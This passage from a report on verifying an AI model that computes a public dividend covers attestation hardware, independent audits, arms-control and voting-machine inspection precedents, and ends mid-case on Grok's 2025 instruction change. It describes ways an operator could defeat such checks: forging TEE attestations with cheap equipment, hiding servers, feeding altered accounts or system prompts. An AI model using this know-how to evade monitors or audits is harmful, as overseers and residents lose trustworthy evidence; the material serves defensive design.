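The first two rows of this table follow Petrie and Aarne's account from 2025, and the others follow Cankaya's from 2026.

| Part | Already built | Still on paper or untested |
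|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Open-source security chips; a flexHEG prototype that measures power use | A guarantee processor on an accelerator's data path |
| Secure enclosure | Sealed modules for small security processors | An enclosure for AI accelerators, which give off up to 1,200 watts each |
| Network taps | Commercial taps, such as those that record traffic at the Frankfurt stock exchange | Taps that have survived attacks by two hostile parties |
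| Filter for hidden signals | A research version on a reprogrammed network switch | A version with fixed circuits and no software |
| Exact reruns | Proof-of-concept software, shown on a model with 4 billion parameters | A fast version for large models |

The power-measuring prototype can help identify what kind of work an accelerator is doing, but it could not block a model with the wrong digest from running.

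Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large data centres by 2027, but they estimated it would take 2–4 years, so work would have had to begin at once and go smoothly. An operator making its promise in late 2026 would have to start with attested commercial chips. The residents could ask it to commit, in the same document, to moving the enforcing model to sealed hardware by a fixed date.

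## The case for independent inspectors

Even sealed hardware sits in a building that the operator owns. Cankaya's network taps miss traffic on any cable that bypasses them, so someone has to check the site for such cables. A matching digest will not reveal a second server in the next room, but an inspector with a right of entry could find it. Supporters of inspection therefore want experts chosen by someone other than the operator to enter the building, examine the machines and question the staff.

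In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. The companies would have to show the auditors confidential information. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details private and outsiders need expert help to interpret them. The proposal does not deal with dividends, but its auditors would also have to find out whether the model they examine is the one in use.

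Brundage and colleagues warn of *abstraction errors*, in which auditors correctly assess what they examined but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. A company has many models and versions at once, so auditors may approve the safest one and never see a riskier one. Or someone may change the software around the model after the audit. Brundage and colleagues would therefore examine a company's models, computing hardware and management together. After checking the enforcing model, inspectors for the dividend would likewise have to count the operator's other servers, find out who can edit the model's instructions, and ask who prepares the accounts.

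### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at the higher levels see more, stay longer and take less on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors may see | Rough cost | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, and a little internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
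| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and secret systems |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The weights of every model, training data, computing records, and any decision they ask about | Several million dollars a year | Tampered monitoring, collusion, corrupted hardware supplies |
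| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice access to buildings and staff | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw |

Auditors at AAL-2 and above check that the audited model is the deployed one. At AAL-2 they use a statistical signature of the model, which is related to the tests that outsiders can run. But they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and residents who suspect a $1 billion fraud cannot assume that. Brundage and colleagues concede that even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high.

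Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for such a party. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the company separately. They would make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and try to defeat the monitoring equipment themselves. The aim is to catch even fairly small secret jobs, and a ruling on one set of accounts is a very small job. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

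Two rival teams could watch one machine for one afternoon in January without any new technology, so the residents would not have to wait for that part of the inspection. Finding a secret second server is harder, because the inspectors would have to account for all of the operator's computing, which Brundage and colleagues call technically challenging.

### What each side wants to hide

Inspectors need to see things that the operator wants to hide, and they have secrets of their own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Let P_M be the information that a model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a *privacy problem* if the two overlap:

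P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

It becomes a *mutual privacy problem* if the evaluator's private information, P_E, also overlaps with what the owner requires from the evaluator, R_M:

P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In the dividend case, the operator might want to hide the weights and the accounts, but the inspectors need to see both. The inspectors, in turn, want to hide their test accounts so that the operator cannot prepare for them. But the operator can fairly ask what the inspectors will run on its machine, since a program that tests a model could also copy it.

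The model's version can also be secret. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner may be tempted to show evaluators one version and deploy another, because the version that tests best may not be the most useful commercially. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing else about it. A digest would serve the residents better, since the operator cannot attach it to a different file.

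These arrangements often put evaluators at a disadvantage. The company can record any questions they send through its servers. Bucknall and colleagues give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, and not on the fully private ones.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial that protected both sides. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how the parties could all inspect a program and then run it on private data from several organisations. Harack sees this as an improvement on human inspectors, who remember what they see. The parties can read every byte of a program and confirm that it keeps and transmits only what they agreed.

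The trial used trusted execution environments on Nvidia H100 chips. Harack thinks AI companies and public bodies could apply the method at scale now, although Brundage and colleagues note that it has run only on small systems outside production so far. Harack also warns against relying on such chips if a great power is trying to break them. For the most sensitive secrets, he suggests a sealed room like Cankaya's, but in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

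If the operator publishes the enforcing model's weights, the inspectors can run their secret tests on their own computers, and only the accounts still need protection.

### Resident inspectors at missile factories

The INF Treaty, which came into force in June 1988, banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled missiles, and the Soviets to a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

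The Votkinsk factory had assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The Americans wanted to be sure that a railcar leaving with a declared SS-25 did not contain an SS-20, so they brought an X-ray system called CargoScan. According to FAS, it could tell the two apart by measuring the missile's second stage.

The inspecting country supplied the monitoring equipment, and the host could examine it. When the Soviet monitoring building arrived in the United States, American officials inspected it at the airport. At Votkinsk, according to FAS, Soviet officials had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, then the equipment and the procedures for using it.

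Inspection went on day and night. FAS reports that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna plant each week, and that the Soviets observed or inspected every one that left. When the Americans declared a vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile stage, the Soviets measured its cargo with a tape and a fixed rod. They also walked the two-mile fence at random times.

The hosts tightly controlled the inspectors' movements. An American nurse at Votkinsk recalled living with 29 colleagues on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask 24 hours in advance for permission to leave, often did not get it, and always went out under escort.

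The system's most serious failure came in March 1990. According to FAS, a railcar carrying a missile left the factory on March 1, but Soviet officials had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready and refused to let the Americans scan the railcar. Both sides agreed to hold it in a building under constant American observation. On March 9 the Soviets announced that the railcar would leave. The American commander declared that the Soviets had denied his government its treaty rights, ordered photographs, and asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister, which they did. Two more railcars left that day without a scan.

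The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The two governments sent a joint team of experts, who spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes to the procedure. By the end of the month CargoScan was working. Portal monitoring under the treaty continued until May 31, 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

Every payment order for the dividend has to pass through the bank, which makes the bank the closest equivalent to the gate of a missile factory. But inspectors at a factory gate can measure a missile as it leaves, and inspectors at the bank couldn't tell from a $9 billion payment order which model wrote it, so they would have to be at the machine when it reads the accounts.

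### Checking voting machines against a digest

American election officials already check installed voting software against a digest (a cryptographic hash) of the certified version. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) runs a voluntary national certification programme, and a draft revision of its *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2024) sets out the rules. The process has four main steps.

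1. An accredited laboratory tests the voting system and reviews its source code.
2. The laboratory compiles the certified software on a computer that it controls and has completely erased. The EAC lets the manufacturer watch.
3. The laboratory produces the list of trusted digests and gives it to the EAC.
4. The manufacturer supplies a tool with which officials can compute digests of the installed software and compare them with the list.

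The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a training course for county officials, shows how this works locally. Counties get the trusted digests from the state, which gets them from the EAC. They check equipment when it arrives, and before an election they check ten devices of each type or 5% of that type, whichever is fewer. A county with 60 ballot-marking devices therefore checks three, which gives it a 5% chance of including a single altered device if it picks the three at random.

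The EAC's own inspections are less frequent. It reviews factories at least once every two years and must give at least 24 hours' notice. It examines machines in use only when state or local officials invite or allow it to.

The EAC's *What is hash validation and why should election officials care?* tells officials not to install software whose digest does not match. After a mismatch, the Texas course tells them to check that they used the right file, review their steps, and contact the manufacturer or the state if they need help. In serious cases the EAC can investigate and withdraw the system's certification. The manufacturer first gets a chance to correct the fault, and the system stays certified until the EAC makes a final decision.

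In 2020, Texas discovered that a successful software check could be meaningless. *Voting's Hash Problem*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, describes how Brian Mechler, an engineer testing ES&S voting software for the state, forgot to load the trusted hashes. The manufacturer's tool reported a match anyway, and it did so for every ES&S model he tested.

According to Mechler's report and officials' emails, ES&S's own employees sometimes ran the checks, though the company denies this. When the checks found real mismatches, ES&S blamed them on a small image file containing a copyright date and told counties to ignore them. A state lawyer objected that the counties had only the company's word for this, since the check could not distinguish an expected mismatch from a malicious one. The federal laboratories examined the file and agreed it was no concern. With the presidential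 election weeks away, the state let counties use the software.

*Zero Day* found no sign that the laboratories had tested such tools, rather than just checked that the manufacturer had submitted one. The EAC's draft manual requires the laboratories to test the tools. It also requires tools that can obtain digests without using software on the voting machine.

| | Missile factories | Voting machines |
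|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the equipment? | The inspecting country, subject to the host's approval | The manufacturer supplied the tool, and a laboratory the trusted digests |
| How often were there checks? | Day and night, on every vehicle leaving | In Texas, on delivery and on a sample before elections; factory reviews at least every two years |
| What did a failed check trigger? | In March 1990, photographs, an opened canister, a diplomatic protest and a joint investigation | Repeated checks and calls for help, with decertification possible in serious cases |

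Digests are far more precise than a measuring tape, but Texas counties relied on a program written by the company they were checking, whereas the Soviet inspectors knew who had brought the tape. Inspectors of the enforcing model should therefore bring their own software for comparing digests and first test it on a file they know to be wrong.

### Audit rules and pledges in 2026

Recent American steps towards outside scrutiny of AI companies include annual audits from 2028 under Illinois's SB 315 and a registry of auditors in California. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded outside evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord provided for an external auditor.

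A general duty to hire an auditor would not guarantee the residents the check they need. An AAL-1 audit can consist of a few weeks of questions and interviews, without comparing the audited model with the deployed one. The promise should therefore require the inspectors to compare the two and specify how and when.

### Who pays the inspectors

Voting-machine manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their products. The EAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the commission has no legal authority to collect these payments. If Congress granted it that authority, the EAC would assign each system to a laboratory and pay the costs itself.

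An auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company.
- Audit firms should not depend on one client for a large part of their revenue. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.
- Firms should keep auditing separate from consulting.
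- People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, should normally wait for a period first.
- Contracts should follow standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.
- An oversight body should examine the auditors' work and be able to revoke their accreditation.

At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

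Few people know enough about frontier AI to audit it, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let experts who disclose their holdings work on parts of an audit, but not lead it. The 10% limit could also be hard to meet because there are few frontier companies to serve as clients.

Funding inspections is a minor obstacle for the dividend. If inspection cost $5 million a year, the bank could deduct 50 cents from each resident's $1,000 and pay the inspectors directly. A court could choose the firm by lottery from an approved list, so the operator would have no influence over the next contract.

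### Visits by appointment and changes between visits

If the residents' inspectors had to give the 24 hours' notice that the EAC gives factories, the operator could restore the original model before they arrived. AAL-4 includes unannounced visits partly for this reason. But the operator chooses when to run the annual ruling, and a surprise visit in June would not show what happened in January. The promise could instead fix the date and place of the ruling and require inspectors to be present from the time the model is loaded until the order is signed. Inspectors could make surprise visits during the rest of the year to look for undeclared servers.

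An operator can also change the system as soon as the inspectors have left. Brundage and colleagues would therefore check most often the things that change fastest. Auditors would review management once or twice a year, examine new versions when the company releases them, and use automated tools to monitor the system's settings continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions on which it depends, and auditors would downgrade or suspend it if any of those conditions changed. Under a similar EAC rule, any unauthorised modification voids a voting system's certificate, but someone has to notice the modification first.

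Inspection teams at Votkinsk and Magna avoided such gaps by staying on site continuously. That would be practical for a single machine, but people who spend years in someone else's building may come to trust their hosts or stop paying attention. Regular rotation would help. At Magna, no Soviet team leader stayed more than about three months at a time.

### Inspectors who depend on the operator's records

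The operator writes many of the records that an auditor reads. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-3, auditors can see everything but still assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended. A dishonest operator would try to give auditors complete, consistent and false logs.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors sample logs at random, compare private documents with public ones, and track computing power use to find systems the company has not declared. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. For the dividend, the bank could treat a refusal like a missing proof and pay the residents from the reserve.

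Inspectors can also produce their own records. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, from a later arms control treaty, allows the inspecting side to install listed monitoring equipment, including cameras, at a factory. The residents' inspectors could ask for cameras on the server room and a meter on its power supply, with the recordings sent directly to a court.

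Employees may know things that the logs and cameras don't show. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at AAL-4, bounties for revealing undeclared computing. A bounty of 5% of the money recovered would pay $50 million to someone who exposed the missing $1 billion. Few employees could expect to earn as much by keeping quiet, though the operator could offer more. But an operator that relies on AI agents may have few employees who know about the fraud. The promise could require the operator to keep several people in jobs where they would see the accounts, the model and the payment order.

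### When the operator is a government

A government that owes the dividend can dismiss the auditors, rewrite the rules on their independence or prosecute the whistleblower. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to secret information, and say the audit teams may need representatives from several jurisdictions. If the suspect is the government itself, the residents depend on the foreign representatives.

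Missile inspection worked between two governments that deeply distrusted each other, partly because each had inspectors in the other's country. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and either side could have retaliated if its inspectors were mistreated. Residents have no similar way to retaliate against their own government. A rival state might inspect on their behalf, but it would care mainly about its own relations with the operator and could keep quiet about a fraud in exchange for a trade agreement.

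Several rival inspection teams would be harder to bribe than one. If the operator had a 30% chance of buying the silence of each of three teams, and their decisions were independent, it would have only a 2.7% chance of silencing all three. This calculation depends on independence, because teams that used the same software or reported to allied governments might all fail together.

More teams also mean more false accusations, whether from error or malice. If each team had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one of the three would do so would be about 14%. The teams should therefore support any accusation with evidence that the others can check, such as a digest they can recompute from the same file.

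## Can the owner of the machines forge the evidence?

A rival inspection team can check a file's digest by recomputing it from its own copy, but it cannot recompute a chip's signature. Anyone who relies on a signed attestation therefore has to assume that only the chip could have signed it, even though the chip is in the operator's building.

Sceptics of attestation start from the assumption that the owner of the machines can forge the evidence. A digital signature shows that somebody used a particular secret key, but not where they used it. This hardly matters as long as the key stays inside a genuine processor, because the processor signs only what it has measured. But an operator with a copy of the key could sign anything on an ordinary computer. In January it could run a lenient model and sign a report that names the original weights, the approved software, the auditors' random number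 and an order for $9 billion. The report would pass every check, and studying the signature more closely would not help the residents, because the signature would be genuine.

Unlike a burglar, the operator can also work on the machine for months undisturbed, practise on spare machines of the same type, and hire specialists. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) accepts that recent attacks on trusted execution environments (also called secure enclaves) need physical access. He adds: "But that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Rob Stubbs, a reader, disagrees in the comments. He sees the main benefit as protection from malicious software on the same machine, and thinks a processor can hardly defend a whole computer against physical attack.

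### Isolation, measurement and custody

The two men are talking about different assurances. An engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses these chips, distinguishes three in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

| Assurance | What the residents want to know | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Can the operator's administrators read or alter the program while it runs? | The chip's manufacturer |
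| Measurement | Which software did the machine load? | The chip's manufacturer |
| Custody | Who physically holds the machine, and has anyone tampered with it? | Nobody |

A signed report covers isolation and measurement, but not the machine's physical integrity. Flashbots, a company that develops blockchain software, points out that an operator can produce a valid attestation from a server in a basement. The Ritual engineer writes that until 2025, one could still argue that a valid report was indirect evidence of physical integrity. The engineer thinks that argument no longer works, because someone who holds the machine can now defeat isolation and measurement cheaply.

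### What $1,000 of equipment achieved

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to obtain attestation keys from Intel servers that were fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. According to *Physical integrity*, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest trust level. Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

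The attack also defeats the check on GPUs. SecurityWeek reported that Nvidia's confidential mode relies on the main processor's protected environment as its trust anchor. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from another computer as their own and passed Nvidia's check while running workloads without any protection, including a front end for a language model. The PAL\*M prototype relies on the same pairing of an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU.

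On AMD servers, the researchers obtained the secret keys of a program inside the protected environment, rather than attestation keys. That could be just as damaging for the dividend, because if the enforcing model's software held a key for signing payment orders, the operator could copy it and sign its own orders. On Intel machines, the researchers took one network's master key in a similar way, without using an attestation key. Protecting attestation keys better would therefore not be enough.

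The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody had found the attack in use outside the laboratory. But a forged report carries a valid signature, so outsiders would have little evidence if an owner used one.

### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of server processors and says such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. When WireTap and Battering RAM appeared, Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and cited a 2021 paper in which it had already stated this limit. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

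This position is reasonable for the cloud customers who usually rely on these chips. Intel advises people who rely on attestations to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". For the residents, though, the exclusion covers the party they suspect, the owner of the machines.

A software update cannot repair the chips already on sale. The weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change those circuits through microcode, the updatable part of a processor's internal instructions. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers used stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server chips use weaker encryption so that they can protect up to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for stronger hardware unrealistic for now. An operator that installs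 today's servers will have the weakness for as long as it uses them, so a thirty-year promise would have to include a schedule for replacing them.

Manufacturers can repair some other flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that also requires physical access and falls outside the protections AMD promises, but AMD released fixes in December 2025. Another flaw, found in 2026, can be exploited with software alone. Tom's Hardware reported in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* that researchers at ETH Zurich had found that a cloud host could use it to read and alter protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD has since released fixes for this flaw too. Auditors therefore have good reason to reject reports from machines without the latest updates, but no update fixes TEE.fail.

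### Guards, reputation and whistleblowers

Supporters of attestation reply that an attacker must first reach the machine. *Physical integrity* says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would need people to get equipment past the guards, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, and any of them might leave traces or talk. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, says in the post that no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". Glaze also thinks it was a mistake to try to remove all need to trust the host.

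*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) bases a security scheme on the same reasoning. It treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, on the assumption that the data centre would lose more in reputation and future revenue by tampering than it could gain.

That assumption is plausible if the operator rents its machine from a cloud company that has no financial stake in the dividend. Suppose exposure would cost the cloud company $50 billion. If the company puts the chance of exposure at 5%, it expects to lose $2.5 billion by cheating, which is more than the operator could offer from a $1 billion fraud. At a 1% chance, the expected loss falls to $500 million, so the operator could pay the company $700 million and still profit. Bribing a single technician would be far cheaper, and the technician might need only 15 minutes with the machine.

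If the operator owns the data centre, the guards work for the party suspected of modifying the system and can keep inspectors out. Residents also can't switch to another operator after a scandal, as cloud customers can.

One reader of *Physical integrity* asked whether the argument amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that these companies' control of their buildings closes the physical gap today, but conceded that governments could still pressure them. The residents could accept this answer if a neutral cloud company hosted the system, but not if the operator hosted it.

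### Signed statements about who owns a chip

Residents who want the enforcing model to run in a neutral company's building need evidence that it does. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft standard for the evidence Intel proposes, a signed statement of who owns a machine. Each Intel platform covered by the draft has an identifier that also appears in its attestations. The platform's owner, or a company that manages it, signs a statement that the platform with that identifier belongs to a named owner. A verifier who finds the same identifier in the statement and the attestation learns whom the statement names as the machine's owner. Intel does not sign these statements, but it has begun to release software for making them.

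Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm chips, and any organisation can use it. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The check catches one obvious trick, where an operator copies the key from a spare server and passes off that server's reports as the approved server's. The manufacturer's certificate ties the copied key to the spare server's chip, so the identifiers do not match.

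TEE Anchor does not protect against someone with physical access to the approved machine. Sakurai excludes that case and makes the organisation that endorses the chip responsible for guarding it. If the operator signed the endorsement, it would therefore confirm only that the operator holds the chip, which is what already worried the residents.

The endorsement becomes useful if somebody else signs it. A court could buy a server, keep it in its own building and endorse its chip. The bank could then refuse payment orders attested by any other chip. Chuang and colleagues mention lists of approved processors as one of the stricter remedies.

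The court would have to close two gaps. First, somebody might have copied the server's keys before the court received it. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset such keys when they install a machine. On Intel servers, a reset also creates a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer match. Second, an endorsement can remain valid after it stops being true. Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If the court sold the server after a year, verifiers could accept the endorsement for another four unless they checked a separate list of withdrawn endorsements. An endorsement valid only for the month of the ruling would avoid this.

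### Evidence of where the machine is

Some schemes provide evidence of a machine's location without requiring its owner to certify each chip. Flashbots reports that Google now has a public registry where anyone can look up an Intel chip's identifier to see whether the chip belongs to Google. This is enough to expose an operator that claims to use Google's cloud but runs the server in its own basement. It offers no protection if Google is the operator, because Google keeps the registry.

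Rezabek and colleagues use two roots of trust, the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company. A second security component, certified by the cloud company, signs its own record of how the machine started, and the verifier checks that both records come from the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues prove that this works even if the host's software is malicious, assuming, among other things, that the cloud company protects the hardware.

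The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies less on any single company. Sakurai describes a shared, append-only register that several independent organisations manage. Members may visit a machine to witness its location, and they vote before adding it to the register. According to *Physical integrity*, human witnesses are the only part of the scheme in operation, and they cannot check every processor in a large network. The dividend needs only one processor, so this limit does not affect it. The witnesses could include people the residents choose.

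But witnesses, like visiting inspectors, don't watch the machine between visits. The alliance plans a higher tier with continuous monitoring, but nobody has deployed it. Until someone does, guards or a tamper-responding enclosure would have to protect the machine after the witnesses leave.

### The same ruling at rival operators

The residents could also avoid depending on one machine. The parties could give the same model and the same accounts to several operators with conflicting interests, such as a university, a foreign cloud company and the residents' own auditors. The bank would pay without question only if all the payment orders matched.

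*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity from confidentiality. Computational integrity means that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Confidentiality means that the program, input or output stays hidden from people who should not see it. Blockchains, in which many computers run the same program and agree on the result, aim for integrity but do not provide confidentiality by themselves.

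Adding operators improves integrity because a single honest one can reveal a disagreement, but it harms confidentiality because each operator that receives the accounts could leak them. Suppose each of *n* operators has an independent chance *p* of being corrupt. A false order can pass unnoticed only if all of them are corrupt, which has probability pⁿ. The accounts can leak if at least one is corrupt, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, going from one operator to three lowers the first probability from 10% to 0.1% and raises the second from 10% to about 27%.

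| Operators | Chance that a false order could pass | Chance that the accounts could leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

As with the inspection teams, these figures assume that the operators are independent, so the parties should choose operators with different owners, suppliers and home countries. Every operator should also use the whole-number version of the model, so that rounding does not make honest operators disagree. If the orders still differ, a judge can use the halving procedure to find which operator is wrong.

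*Physical integrity* suggests restoring secrecy with multi-party computation, which splits data among several computers so that no single one sees all of it. This is considerably slower and uses much more network traffic, but a yearly ruling could tolerate more delay than a chat service. Alternatively, the rival operators could run the model on attested chips purely to keep the accounts secret. If one of them then broke its chip, the suspected operator's accounts might leak, but the money it owes would not be at risk, because the residents would still have the other operators' results.

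### Firmware that outsiders cannot read

Even if a chip's keys are safe, it may attest to software that nobody outside the cloud company has been able to examine. For example, the firmware that starts a machine usually comes partly from that company.

*Physical integrity* compares three large cloud companies. Google signs a measurement of its firmware and publishes the compiled program, but not the source code. Outsiders can confirm that a machine loaded Google's program, but they would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. The post argues that Google could hide a backdoor in the compiled program, and that publishing the source would still leave another way to insert one. Microsoft has published the source of the equivalent layer, but customers cannot show that the running copy came from that source. Amazon's Nitro system does not encrypt memory, and customers accept Amazon as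 the root of trust.

Large companies have similar difficulties with each other's products. When Google reviewed Intel's technology for protected virtual machines, it could not examine one component because the source code was unavailable. CENSUS, a security company, tested Google cloud machines with Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but CENSUS also found firmware at the root of the process that outsiders could not verify.

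A cloud company that owed the dividend could therefore write the firmware, run it on its own machines and present an accurate measurement of it, though none of this is evidence that a backdoor exists. The residents should insist on firmware that programmers can read and compile to the measured digest. Some hosting companies rent out whole Intel servers without adding their own proprietary firmware to the attestation chain. Using one of them would leave less code to examine, though the manufacturer's code would remain. Running the model at several operators would also help, provided they did not all use the same firmware.

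### Orders from a government

A government may not need to attack a machine if it can give orders to the companies that make or host it. *Physical integrity* reports that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. A cloud company that received such an order could not tell its customers, so the fear of a whistleblower would offer much less protection than it does against ordinary fraud.

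The post considers government orders to cloud companies and chip manufacturers. A cloud company controls the network, storage and firmware around a protected program, so a government could order it to record data that leaves the program's memory. A chip manufacturer might hold copies of the root keys it placed in its processors, and a government could demand those. With both the data and the keys, the government could defeat the protection without visiting the data centre. The engineer calls the part about manufacturers' keys speculative. The post also does not show that a national security letter, which is a demand for records, could legally compel a company to hand over signing keys or change its firmware.

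Even the possibility of forgery matters to residents whose own government owes them the dividend. With a copy of the manufacturer's keys, that government could sign false reports without touching a machine, and the court that guards the approved server may answer to the same government. Glaze is more hopeful, at least about secrecy. She thinks confidential computing is meant to make forced disclosure of customers' data too difficult technically. The engineer replies that this argument depends on a particular legal and business system and may fail elsewhere.

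Using operators in several countries would protect the ruling from tampering better than it would protect the accounts from exposure. A government that corrupted every machine within its borders could not change the result of an honest run abroad, but one compromised country would be enough to expose any data that all the operators held. A rival state that reruns a public model would not have to trust anyone's attestation, but it would still need the accounts. The debtor government might refuse to send them abroad, so the two sides should agree in the promise, before the first payment, on whether it must.

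### A contest for the owner's side

TEE.fail showed that the owner of today's Intel servers can forge the evidence. It is not yet known whether an owner could also defeat newer chips, sealed servers or a combination of several checks. A public contest could provide better evidence on this than the manufacturers' assurances.

The organisers would publish a model and its digest and give each team a machine to keep for six months, with permission to do anything to it. On a fixed day they would release a fresh random number and a set of invented accounts. A team would win if the verifiers accepted an order that the original model would not have produced. The organisers could work out the correct order in advance by running their own copy. Each winning team would report how much it spent, how long it took and any traces it left, and would privately tell the manufacturer how it succeeded.

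A single winner would show that the arrangement could not protect $1 billion a year, unless the attack cost almost that much. A contest with no winner would be weaker evidence, because even if 20 equally capable teams worked independently and all failed, the organisers could say with 95% confidence only that such a team's chance of success was below about 14% (0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05). A rich operator could also hire better people, perhaps by paying them more than the prize. The organisers would have to offer a large prize and repeat the contest for each new generation of chips.

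A second contest could test the machine in its real setting, with the guards, cameras, registers and rival operators in place. Teams would act as the operator's management and try to obtain a false order without any of these safeguards detecting it. This would show whether the combined checks can protect residents even if each one can be defeated on its own.

Neither contest could reveal whether a manufacturer keeps copies of its chips' root keys. Manufacturers would have to either let witnesses from several countries watch them create the keys and destroy any copies, or build chips that generate their own keys and never release them.

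## Is the verified model the one that decides?

Even if the chips are trustworthy, the building is guarded, and the machine has loaded the original weights, the residents could still receive $900 each instead of $1,000. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) summarizes the reason as "Model ≠ Deployed System". An AI service's answers come from several pieces of software, and the model is only one of them. An operator that cannot change the weights can still change the other software, the accounts fed into the system, or the payments that come out.

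### New instructions for the same weights

The system prompt is the easiest part to change. Suppose that in December someone adds an instruction for the enforcing model to exclude income whose legal status is in doubt. The operator's lawyers then raise doubts about $5 billion of income. The model excludes that income as instructed, and the order comes to $9 billion.

Commercial services often change the text a model receives before the user's question. *AgentProv* (2026) reports a scan of 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Of those services, 44% departed from the model's official conversation format, and some also added hidden system prompts.

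Outside tests can detect such changes but are bad at telling harmless ones from harmful ones. In *AgentProv*'s experiments, a system prompt of one blank space made model equality testing reject three of five unmodified models. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a service is using a particular known prompt. Given two services running the same model, only one of which used the prompt, the test ranked that one higher 87.6% of the time. But on a task whose answers were short and in a fixed format, as payment orders also are, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the test's score from 97.8% to 54.7%, where guessing would score 50%.

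A signed report that includes a digest of the instructions would be better evidence. If the operator has published the instructions, auditors can also use them to rerun the ruling and check whether the result is $10 billion.

### Grok's instructions in May 2025

A change to a public model's instructions has already altered its answers. In May 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

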